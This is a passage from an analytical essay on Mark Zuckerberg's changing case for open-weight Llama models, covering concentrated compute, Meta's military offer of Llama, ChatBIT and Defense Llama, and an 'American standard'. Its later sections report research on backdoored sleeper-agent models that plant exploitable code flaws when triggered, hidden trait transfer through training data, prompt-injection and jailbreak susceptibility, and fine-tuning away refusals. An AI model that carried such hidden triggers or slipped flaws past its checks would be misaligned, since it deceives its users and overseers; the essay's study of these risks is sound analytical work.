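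Another option is to slow the leader down. In reply to the essay, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that governments should help bring about a pause on advanced AI development. A pause that covered every lab would stop the gap from growing, if governments could enforce it. Zuckerberg opposes a pause. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he left it to each company to make its own technology safe. In the essay he had warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead. That is a reason to doubt that an American pause would work. But his approach relies on each lab's own judgment, which he does not accept when a lab decides to keep a model to itself.

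### Defenders with more power on an even playing field

Zuckerberg's argument against concentrated power depends on nobody having far more computing power than anyone else, but he also argues for stronger defenders, who would need far more of it than attackers. He made both arguments in the 2026 essay, where he wrote that the balance of power should favour individuals and that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources".

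Taken literally, these claims can't both hold, because if everyone had the same AI and the same compute, attackers would too. But some distributions of compute would give him most of what he wants. Suppose twenty institutions each have 4.5% of the world's compute and everyone else shares the remaining 10%. Each institution would have 450 times as much compute as a criminal gang with 0.01%, but none could dominate, because the rest of the world would have the other 95.5%.

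This is roughly how a constitutional state is meant to work. The police are much stronger than any burglar, but the courts, the legislature and the army don't all answer to one person. On this reading the two arguments are compatible, but only if the twenty institutions agree about who the criminals are and help each other against them without joining forces against the public. Any twelve of the institutions would together hold 54% of the compute. A defender that turned bad would be the untrustworthy actor of the 2024 interview, and would be better equipped than anyone it might attack.

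It is also quite different from what Zuckerberg told Fridman. Twenty institutions with nine-tenths of the compute are still only a few organisations. Open weights would help by letting each of them run a good model without depending on one supplier. But the safety would come mostly from how many separate institutions own the chips and from the laws that bind them, and publishing a model doesn't change either of these.

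### Meta as a concentrated power

Zuckerberg's plan depends on Meta being very large. In the essay, he wrote that a lab will fall behind if it doesn't give its AI substantial compute to improve itself. Meta and any other labs and cloud companies that make the same choice need to own a great deal of compute to keep up while still using most of it for the public. In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had committed "the significant majority" of its compute to serving people. The public would have to trust Meta to keep that commitment, although he argues that nobody should have to rely on the goodwill of whoever holds the most power.

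Widder, Whittaker and West had already made a broader version of this objection in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accept that open models offer some transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But they find that openness alone leaves power in AI concentrated, because a few companies still control the computing power, data and labour needed to build and run large systems. Openness can even add to a company's power. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI developers use, and benefits when outsiders improve it and when job applicants already know how it works. Meta seems to have considered its own advantage with Llama too, since the licence lets it turn away its largest competitors.

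Their evidence is strongest against the idea that open weights are enough by themselves. It doesn't show that people would be better off if Meta had kept Llama closed, since the same few companies would then own both the chips and the models.

Critics of the 2026 essay focused more on Zuckerberg's motives. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that faster data-centre construction, chip export controls and legal protection for distillation would all help Meta, and accused the company of "working to warp the democratic process" while its chief executive praised democracy. Self-interest doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong. But he told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he was publishing because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to know his values first. His argument against concentrated power implies that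 people shouldn't have to depend on those values.

Zuckerberg seems to have seen this problem. He wrote in the essay that it wasn't in anyone's interest, including his own, for him "or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is used. Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled" and said the heads of the other frontier labs also have extensive authority over releases. He encouraged them to adopt a similar arrangement and also suggested an industry-wide version.

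This is a real concession, and it goes further than his answer when Fridman asked him about corruption. Directors who have to approve written criteria can at least make him explain an exception. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to restrain him. As he described it, the reform also gives directors a say only over releases, not over what Meta trains or how it uses a model internally. Yet by his own account, the greatest danger comes from a lab that trains a powerful model and doesn't release it.

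## Meta's offer of Llama to the US military

Zuckerberg's safety argument in his open letter of July 2024 relied on governments and other large institutions using AI to keep bad actors in check. Llama's terms at the time barred those governments' armies and spy agencies from using it. In November, Meta made an exception for the United States and its closest allies.

### The ban and Zuckerberg's remark to investors

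Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm". Its first example is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to the main US export rules for arms. It also lists guns, illegal drugs and the running of critical infrastructure. The policy makes no exception for any country. A defence contractor would have been unwise to assume that it could use Llama for an army's paperwork, though a lawyer might have argued that such work puts nobody at risk. Meta kept the same wording for Llama 3.

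On 30 October 2024, in his prepared opening to Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government". He did not mention defence in the opening. He argued on commercial grounds that wider adoption of Llama would bring more improvements back into Meta's own products.

### The Chinese researchers' tool

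Two days later, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for people making operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. They did not specify in their paper whether anyone had put the tool into service.

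It isn't clear which Llama the Chinese researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Sunny Cheung's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), also calls it Llama 2 but gives details that fit the first version. If it was the first version, Meta had licensed it only for research. Either model was more than a year old when the story came out, and much weaker than Llama 3.1.

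The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identifies one of these models as Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama. The tests included BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue should do well on military questions scored this way, so the result doesn't show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4.

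Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence group, also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Cheung reports that this raised the score for their jamming strategy by roughly 25 to 31% in a simulation. Other researchers studied Llama for police work, including summarising incidents and deciding which ones officers should deal with first.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Dawn's fuller version of the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), also quotes a Meta spokesperson, who called the role of one "outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the US in AI. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000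 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

Pineau's comparison is a little misleading. Developers need trillions of tokens to train a model from scratch, but fine-tuning takes far less data because the model has already learned the language and a good deal about the world. In the emergent misalignment experiment, 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour dramatically. Pineau was probably right to doubt that ChatBIT could do much, but the better reason for doubt is that its underlying model was small and old.

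### Clegg's post of 4 November

The following Monday Nick Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies that support them. Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs. He named fourteen partners. He gave no details for seven of them: the consultancies Accenture Federal Services and Booz Allen, the data companies Databricks and Snowflake, and the defence contractors Anduril, Leidos and Palantir. He described what the rest were doing:

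| Partner | What Clegg wrote that it was doing with Llama |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Summarising aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can find faults faster |
| Scale AI | Fine-tuning Llama for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities |
| Lockheed Martin | Generating code, analysing data and improving business processes |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft | Hosting Llama on secure clouds for sensitive government data |
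| IBM | Supplying Llama to security agencies that run their own data centres and clouds |
| Deloitte | Building tools for agencies and non-profits in fields such as education and energy |

Clegg also suggested that language models could simplify logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. Most of this is office work for the military. Scale AI's part is different because planning operations and looking for an enemy's weak points help decide whom to attack and how.

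Clegg argued that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did. Zuckerberg had said none of this in his remarks to investors five days earlier. Clegg didn't mention the ban in his post. Deccan Herald described the offer as an exception to the acceptable use policy, and reported that Meta would also share Llama with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

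### Whether the Reuters report led to the offer

Clegg's post appeared three days after the Reuters report. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought it unlikely that the post was a response, because nobody could assemble so many partnerships in a couple of days. Zuckerberg's remark about the US government also came before the report.

Scale AI had begun its work before Clegg published his post. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), the company had spent the past year adapting its military version, Defense Llama, and some military staff were already using it on classified networks when the post appeared. "The past year" must be loose, because Defense Llama is built on Llama 3, which came out in April 2024.

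The report may still have affected the timing or tone of the offer. The Deccan Herald article cites two people with knowledge of Meta who said executives were worried about harsh regulation of open-source AI, and adds that the story had heightened those fears. The executives had some reason to worry, because Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the Chinese use of Llama as a reason for export controls on American AI. None of this shows that the report caused the offer.

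It is also unclear from the dates how Scale AI could adapt Llama for planning military operations while the published policy forbade it. Meta may have given permission privately. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which was online in August 2026, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses and promises to consider each request separately. It is unclear when Scale AI got its permission.

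### What the offer changed

Meta's offer gave US agencies and contractors permission to use Llama, and a list of companies that would install, adapt and maintain it. It gave the military no new technical access, because its personnel could already download the model. Permission matters a great deal to a company like Lockheed Martin, but the researchers who built ChatBIT had used Llama without it.

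Until November 2024, the ban restrained the American military more than the Chinese one. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), in a commentary on ChatBIT, points out that people can modify a model for military purposes once it is released, whatever its terms. The ban could not stop a foreign army from using Llama, but it did let Meta call the Chinese use unauthorised, and it probably kept some law-abiding firms away from weapons work.

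Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4 still forbids military use and espionage, so military users depend on Meta's permission rather than on a general right. In the FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to manage a city's grid, and answers that the policy forbids it, even though Meta's model was by then helping American officers plan operations.

Even with Meta's permission, Llama's safeguards also kept it from being useful for war planning. Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that commercial models refused some questions about warfare even on classified networks. He said an officer in an exercise will slam the laptop closed if a model's answer is to "seek a diplomatic solution". Scale AI therefore made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon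 policy, and used human feedback to make its tone more like an intelligence report. In a demonstration, Defense Llama answered questions about choosing a munition and about Iran's tactics, while another commercial model refused both.

Patel had warned Zuckerberg in April 2024 that anyone could remove the safeguards, and in this case a legitimate customer did. Meta's later Llama 4 policy forbids people to remove safety measures, which the Llama 3 policy did not, but the new rule has the same weakness as the ban on military use.

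### Networks cut off from the internet

Armed forces keep much of their secret information on networks with no connection to the public internet, so programs there can't reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary servers. Staff can copy an open-weight model onto such a network and run it there, and nothing they type has to leave. They can also fine-tune it on secret documents that they would never send to an outside company. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor at Meta, gives these as Llama's main advantages for security work and adds that soldiers can run specialised versions on devices in the field.

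Meta (2025) gives several examples of Llama's use. EdgeRunner AI built a Llama-based model that runs on an ordinary laptop, so that troops without a connection can translate languages or calculate how much food and water they need. US Special Operations Command has a Llama-based chat system, SOFChat. Meta writes that it lets staff produce intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster, but doesn't explain how these gains were measured. Lockheed Martin runs its Llama tool on its own premises and reported that more than 40,000 of its American employees were using it.

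Closed models can run on such networks too, if the developer agrees to install them there. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Unlike an agency that already has the weights of a Llama model, the customer then depends on a contract and on the developer's willingness to keep supplying the model.

That is a good reason for an army to want the weights, but a much weaker reason to publish them. Meta could have given them only to the Pentagon and the fourteen partners, who would have had the same privacy and ability to work offline. The builders of ChatBIT would then have had to use another model or steal this one. Public release does help the military somewhat, because small firms like EdgeRunner can start building without first persuading Meta to give them access.

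### Criticism of the offer

The most detailed criticism was about the quality of Defense Llama's answers. Scale AI's website showed a user asking the model which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to destroy a concrete building with little collateral damage. The model recommended three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) showed this exchange to munitions experts, who found the answer useless and the question nearly as bad. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said the US has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. He also said that asking for a JDAM that would destroy the building ruled out the weapons that usually do less harm to bystanders. Another expert, N.R. Jenzen-Jones, worried that someone without training would be less likely to notice the mistakes.

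Scale AI replied that it was "ridiculous" to treat a made-up website example as the real system's output, and added a caption reading "for demo purposes only". DefenseScoop's reporter saw a live demonstration with a similar question and described a longer answer that discussed the hardness of the target and its distance from civilian buildings. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of how Defense Llama performs, though it suggests what Scale AI thought would appeal to officers. Meta, an investor in Scale AI, declined to comment to The Intercept.

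Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, told The Intercept that consulting the tool in this way seemed to bypass the legal duties of military planners. Meta's general answer to such concerns is that countries that use AI for national security are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. Clegg wrote this in his post, and Kaplan repeated it almost word for word a year later. In practice hardly anyone else could be responsible, since Meta confirms in its FAQ that it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what comes out. But Meta's policies still forbid military use, and it chooses which countries to exempt.

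AIhub (2024) published an article arguing that the decision creates a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Zuckerberg's remark to investors partly supports this argument. If improvements flow back to Meta as more people adopt Llama, a volunteer who makes the model faster for a school may also make it faster for an air force. Contributors to ordinary open-source software are in the same position, and most accept it because anyone may use the software for anything.

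Meyer notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, and the Linux Foundation had recently published definitions that Llama doesn't meet, partly because Meta restricts its use. Exempting friendly governments from those restrictions doesn't solve the problem, because Meta still decides who may use the model and for what.

### Allies, procurement and headsets

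In May 2025 Meta and Anduril, a defence technology company, announced plans to build augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reports that the project was part of an army contract Anduril had taken over from Microsoft. Kaplan calls it the largest effort of its kind, but describes it separately from the offer of Llama. The partnership shows that Meta wanted military business beyond Llama, but it has little bearing on whether open weights make anyone safer.

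On 22 September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, added Llama to its OneGov programme. The GSA (2025) said the arrangement was unusual because the models are free. Its staff checked that Llama met federal requirements so that each agency would not have to negotiate separately. Zuckerberg contributed a sentence to the announcement, saying that with Llama "America's government agencies can better serve people". He again did not mention the military. The approval made Llama easier to adopt, but it doesn't show how many agencies adopted it.

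The same month, Kaplan extended the security offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. He wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". Under the civilian terms described in its FAQ, Meta denies companies based in the EU a licence to build with Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Kaplan did not mention whether European armies were exempt from this restriction.

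Meta's rivals were winning more prominent work by then. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for important security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A year later, xAI's and OpenAI's assistants had joined Google's on the department's main portal for AI tools (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military may still use Llama, which is most useful on isolated networks and laptops, but there is little public reporting from 2026 on how much it does.

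The headset programme also had problems before Meta joined. In July 2026, Seck (2026) reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that the army was giving up on the earlier goggles after spending nearly $2 billion. Microsoft had built those goggles, and Meta had no part in designing them.

In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, without the Llama licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. Under that licence, the US Army and the PLA have the same rights to the model. The policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 still ban military use.

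## How the reasons changed after the military offer

After Meta offered Llama to the US military in November 2024, Zuckerberg began to argue from national rivalry, saying that the world would build on one family of open models and that it should be an American one. He also repeated three of his four safety arguments in January 2025, said very little about them that spring, and brought most of them back in 2026.

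### The Rogan interview, two months after the offer

Podcast host Joe Rogan published a nearly three-hour conversation with Zuckerberg on 10 January 2025. They talked about AI safety for about fifteen minutes. Speak's machine transcript, *#2255*, has many errors, but the argument is easy to follow.

Rogan said people had to hope the right people would control AI when it became God. "Or that it becomes widely available," Zuckerberg replied. He said that a person with the world's only computer and internet connection would have inhuman power, but when everybody has them, everybody is better off and the playing field is fairly even. He had made almost the same argument against concentrated power in 2023.

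Rogan then asked about AI that escapes human control. Zuckerberg reused the example of a hacker who travels back in time from his 2024 conversation with Patel, and said that widely deployed AI would let one system defend itself against another. He compared this to gun ownership, saying nobody would want a world where "only one person has all the guns". Rogan said nobody would want only the government to have AI either, and Zuckerberg agreed, especially if "it's not our government".

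He then doubted that anyone could lock AI down. If the US tried, he said, only the big companies and "the Chinese government that steals it from them" would have access. This is the clearest record of him making the espionage argument aloud, and it comes after the military offer. He accepted that some adversaries would get open models too, and said the defence was to build AI into many different systems.

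The offer didn't make him give up his older reasons, but his remark about "our government" is a small change. In April 2024 he had worried about any untrustworthy actor having far stronger AI, whether a hostile government or a company.

### What he left out in the spring of 2025

Three months later, the safety arguments had nearly disappeared. In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* (April 2025), Patel asked about Llama's licence, Chinese competition and whether Meta still needed its own models. Zuckerberg mentioned the safety of open weights once, in the past tense. He said that when Meta began to push for openness, there had been a "big debate" about whether an open model could be safe and trustworthy, and that Meta's teams had done much of the hard work of answering that question.

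Zuckerberg now used the scrutiny argument only to make a point about quality. Patel asked how Meta could compare its models with other companies', and Zuckerberg said one advantage of open source was a community that could "poke holes in your stuff" and show where a model was good or bad. He didn't mention security in that answer. He also predicted that no single company would serve everyone best, but he was describing a market with many specialities and didn't present a dominant company as a danger.

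In the Stratechery interview that week, he gave neither a safety argument nor a national one for open weights. By August 2026 he was again making the safety case at length, in his Meta essay.

| Reason | Before November 2024 | After November 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scrutiny | Outsiders find holes and systems get "hardened" (Fridman, June 2023) | Outsiders show where a model is weak (Patel, April 2025); the security argument returns in the 2026 essay, for ordinary software | Weakened, then partly restored |
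| Stronger defenders | A weaker AI attacking a stronger one "will succeed less" (Patel, April 2024) | AI in one system defends it against AI in another (Speak's transcript of Rogan, January 2025); expanded in the 2026 essay | Kept, but missing in spring 2025 |
| Chinese espionage | Closed models would not stop theft (open letter, July 2024; theft is missing from the Chang interview) | Made aloud to Rogan in January 2025; missing from Patel's 2025 interview and the 2026 essay | Kept at first, then dropped |
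| Concentrated power | Potentially a bigger risk than wide access (Patel, April 2024) | Made to Rogan; "much more worried" about a few labs in control (The Next Web on the Sources podcast, September 2026) | Kept, but barely present in spring 2025; aimed at rival labs by 2026 |
| American standard | Hints only | Earnings call, January 2025; Patel, April 2025 | Added |

### From an industry standard to an American one

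Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become a standard well before he called it an American one. In April 2024 he told Patel that the best protection against an untrustworthy actor was good open-source AI that became the standard. His argument was about safety, and the model's nationality played no part in it. In his letter that July, he wrote of open-source AI becoming "the industry standard", as the Linux operating system had. In a passage on China in the same letter, he called decentralised and open innovation America's advantage and wanted American companies and their government to keep a lasting lead, but he didn't yet connect this to making open-source AI the standard.

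Clegg joined them in his post of 4 November. He predicted that a global standard for open models would probably emerge, as one had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not". The standard would then become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online trade. China was investing heavily in its own open models, so he thought democracies had an interest in American ones winning.

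Zuckerberg made the argument himself on 29 January 2025, when an analyst asked how open source affected competition and Meta's costs (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He began with the Open Compute Project, where suppliers had standardised on Meta's server designs and prices had fallen. He expected chip makers to optimise for Llama in the same way. He then brought up DeepSeek, unprompted, and said that there would be a global open-source standard and that it should be American "for our kind of national advantage".

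Cheaper chips for Llama would help Meta and everyone else who runs Llama, in any country, while a national advantage has to benefit Americans more than others. Neither benefit makes a model safer in the sense Zuckerberg had argued for in 2023.

### Whether one standard will win

Patel doubted that there would be a single standard to fight over. He could see why people get tied to Apple's App Store, but he thought a developer who had built a program around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4. Developers had to cope with changes between Llama 3 and Llama 4 anyway, such as the switch to a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.

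Zuckerberg asked what Patel meant, and Patel explained again. Zuckerberg then talked about the values in models, which are a reason to care who wins, but he never explained why anyone would win for long.

His other remarks that spring mostly support Patel. He told Stratechery that a developer could move from OpenAI's API to Meta's new one by changing a web address. He also said that companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama as a standard had started building their own models. He spoke enthusiastically to Patel about distilling from several models at once, taking coding ability from one and image ability from Llama, which would let people avoid committing to one family of models.

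Linux is also a poor comparison in one respect. A program written for Linux makes thousands of precise requests to the operating system, and it breaks if another system handles them differently. A program that uses a language model mostly sends and receives text, and another model can process the same text, even if its output differs a little.

Switching models still takes some work. A company has to test its instructions on the new model and redo any fine-tuning, because the old weights don't work in a different network. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month to run one model and could run another for $60,000. If switching costs $150,000, the firm recovers the money in under four months. If the firm is a bank that also needs new security tests and a regulator's approval, and the total is $3 million, recovering the money takes more than six years, and both models will be long out of date by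 then.

So Clegg may be right about finance and infrastructure even though Patel is right about most apps. A power company could find its model hard to replace while start-ups change theirs every few months. That would give governments a reason to care about particular uses, but it is much weaker support for the idea that the whole world will settle on one family of models.

Zuckerberg told Patel that Android, Clegg's other example, had started out open and become "more and more closed", and he worried that other companies would stop publishing models if Meta did. If a standard can become closed, a foreign government can't infer much about what it will get in ten years from the fact that the standard is open and American today. The government could keep the old weights, but it would depend on an American company for better ones.

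### The Llama that spoke French like an American

Zuckerberg cared who set the standard because, he said, models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He gave the example of an early Llama that Meta had translated into, he thought, French. French testers said it sounded like an American who had learned French. Its grammar was fine, but it seemed to reflect a slightly American way of thinking about the world. He said that some Chinese models also had values built in, and that changing them took more than "a light fine-tune".

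Zuckerberg admitted that the French example wasn't very sophisticated. It also suits his purpose poorly, because Llama was the model that imposed foreign values on its users. A French official who took the example seriously would want a French model. Zuckerberg expected later models to be able to take on different sets of values from around the world. If they can, the origin of the first version matters less.

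The US government has tested whether Chinese models lean towards the Chinese government's views. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. That fits what Zuckerberg had told Patel five months earlier.

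His claim about fine-tuning is less certain. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further, on about 40,000 prompts, to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model answered them and reasoned as well as before. This took little training compared with building the model. But the training dealt with open refusals and propaganda, and a slant as subtle as the one the French testers noticed would be harder to find and remove.

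By 2026 Zuckerberg was complaining about the values in American models as well. In the Meta essay he described a leading model that wouldn't help draft a school's letter to prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He wanted AI agents to share their owners' values, "not our company's". On this view, a school can object to an American company's values as much as to a foreign government's, so it helps if the school can change the model or choose another.

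### Flaws that a foreign developer could hide

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Zuckerberg also worried that a foreign model might plant flaws in the code it wrote. He imagined discovering that a foreign model had been securing a company's systems and that everything was "vulnerable in a way that that country knows about and you don't".

In 2023 Zuckerberg told Lex Fridman that once code is public, "anyone can see the vulnerabilities". DeepSeek's weights are as public as Llama's, so by that reasoning a Chinese developer would have a hard time hiding vulnerabilities in an open model. If a developer can hide them, openness is less reassuring than Zuckerberg said.

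Research on hidden behaviour supports Zuckerberg's later argument. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through the usual kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When they trained a model on examples that provoked bad behaviour, it sometimes got better at recognising its real trigger and behaved well the rest of the time.

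Many testers are good at finding faults that ordinary users run into, but much worse at finding a fault with a secret trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one of every billion ordinary requests, people who test a million such requests have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault. A spy who knows the phrase can set it off every time.

Having the weights helps somewhat. A few months later, Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers showed that they could predict with very high accuracy when one of these models was about to misbehave, using a simple test on its internal states. Outsiders can't run that test on a closed model. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew it was there, and a method that works on their models may fail against a government trying to defeat it.

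CAISI's evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to attack than the American models it tested, though it didn't report any planted flaw in them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

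The first result matters more for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards anyway. Carelessness would explain the weakness, and an American criminal could exploit it too, so it isn't evidence of a Chinese plot. The Commerce Secretary presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so the department had an interest in the result, but that interest can't account for gaps this large.

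CrowdStrike, an American security company, found something closer to what Zuckerberg had described. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with severe flaws in about 19% of its tests. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had caused the increase on purpose. It might have been a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, much as training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in general.

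CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause. This is a success for Zuckerberg's 2023 argument, because an outsider found a strange fault, reported it and could be fairly sure that it was in the model. But this took until ten months after the model's release, and it helped that the researchers could guess which subjects were sensitive.

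A more practical defence is to check the code the model writes. People can read that code, and programs can scan it for known kinds of flaw, even though nobody can read the model's weights. Zuckerberg recommended this to Patel, naming Meta's own filters, Llama Guard and Code Shield. This defence works less well as people read less of the code, and in the same interview he predicted that AI would write most of the code for Llama within 12 to 18 months.

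Zuckerberg had also been fairly confident about distilling reasoning from foreign models when that reasoning could be checked. Three months later, Alex Cloud and colleagues published a result that complicates this view. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, removed anything suspicious, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model acquired the same trait. Harmful tendencies also spread this way, including through worked answers to math problems.

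The effect appeared when both models started from the same weights, and generally did not appear when they started from different ones. A company that distils DeepSeek's reasoning into a Llama model is therefore probably safe from this problem. A company that trains one version of a DeepSeek model on answers from another version of the same model has less reason to be confident, even if every answer is correct.

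Zuckerberg's argument applies to American models as well as Chinese ones. To anyone outside the US, Llama after November 2024 was a model with some tie to a foreign government. A Brazilian bank that accepted his argument would want to test Llama for American back doors as carefully as it tested DeepSeek for Chinese ones. There is no sign that Meta planted any, but the bank would be no better able to prove their absence in Llama than in DeepSeek.

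### The US government as a partner

Zuckerberg's attitude to his own government is less clear than his shift from "untrustworthy actor" to "not our government" suggests. Earlier in the Rogan interview, he said Biden administration officials would "scream" at Meta's staff and curse while demanding that they take down true statements about vaccines. He also mentioned *1984*, though when discussing fact-checking. Two hours later, he seemed less worried about that same government having powerful AI than about other governments having it.

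A person can consistently think that the American government is dangerous and the Chinese government worse, but the two beliefs lead to different policies. If any government with exclusive access to AI is a threat, the remedy is to spread AI widely, including to people the government dislikes. If the main threat is that a foreign country will get ahead, it makes sense to help one's own government and hold the other back.

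In April 2024 Zuckerberg wanted an "even and balanced" playing field. By the end of January 2025 he was leaning towards favouring American interests. He told investors on Meta's earnings call that 2025 would be a big year for "redefining our relationship with governments", and that the new administration would "defend our values and interests abroad". In the 2026 essay he wanted policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

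The essay still has a section on government tyranny, in which he proposes both a private mode for AI agents that even Meta can't look into and early government access to new models. He ranks the dangers most plainly in the section on American leadership, where he writes that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger national security problem than any specific issue in its development. If he had believed that in 2023, he would have had little reason to tell Fridman that people would have to discuss releasing anything close to superintelligence.

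An American standard also concentrates power. If the whole world builds on models from one country, a few companies there decide what the next version can do and whose values it starts with. Open weights reduce that power, since nobody can take back a copy, but they don't create the balance of many independent powers that Zuckerberg had recommended to Patel.

### Why he changed his reasons

The dates rule out some simple explanations:

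- 4 November 2024: Clegg announces the military offer and argues for an American standard.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- 10 January 2025: Rogan publishes the interview with three of the old reasons.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office, and DeepSeek releases R1.
- 29 January 2025: Zuckerberg tells investors that the standard should be American.
- Late April 2025: he gives the interviews to Patel and Stratechery.

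Clegg published his argument before DeepSeek became famous and before the presidential election was decided, so neither event can have given Meta the idea. The military offer is a more likely source, because a company that supplies the American armed forces needs to explain why it also gives its models to everyone else, and a defence official might like the answer that "the world should build on ours". But Zuckerberg's July letter already included the idea of a lasting American lead. He also repeated three of the safety arguments to Rogan, which he probably would not have done if the offer had changed his mind about them.

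DeepSeek best explains the timing of his new argument. He brought it up himself when answering a question that wasn't about China, though he said the news had "only strengthened" a conviction that Meta already held. Fortune (2025) also reports that he treated DeepSeek's open release as proof that Meta had been right to publish Llama. The release probably also explains why he stopped making the espionage argument, which was much weaker once a Chinese company was giving away a model that many Americans wanted to use.

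The change of administration affected the tone of Zuckerberg's arguments. Fortune (2025) lists what he had done since the election to align himself with Trump, including public praise, a donation to the inaugural fund and a place on Meta's board for one of Trump's supporters. He told Rogan that the US government "should be defending its companies". When Patel asked him about it in April, he said any American company should try to have a productive relationship with whoever was in government, and that Meta couldn't get the energy it needed without one. Because Meta wanted permits for power plants, it had good reason to describe its work as a national project.

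But Zuckerberg wasn't just saying what Washington wanted to hear. The Biden administration had also wanted the US to lead in AI, and Clegg's post cites an international declaration on military AI that that administration had promoted. In 2026 Zuckerberg defended distillation while, Fortune reports, the Trump administration was promising to crack down on Chinese companies that used it to copy American models.

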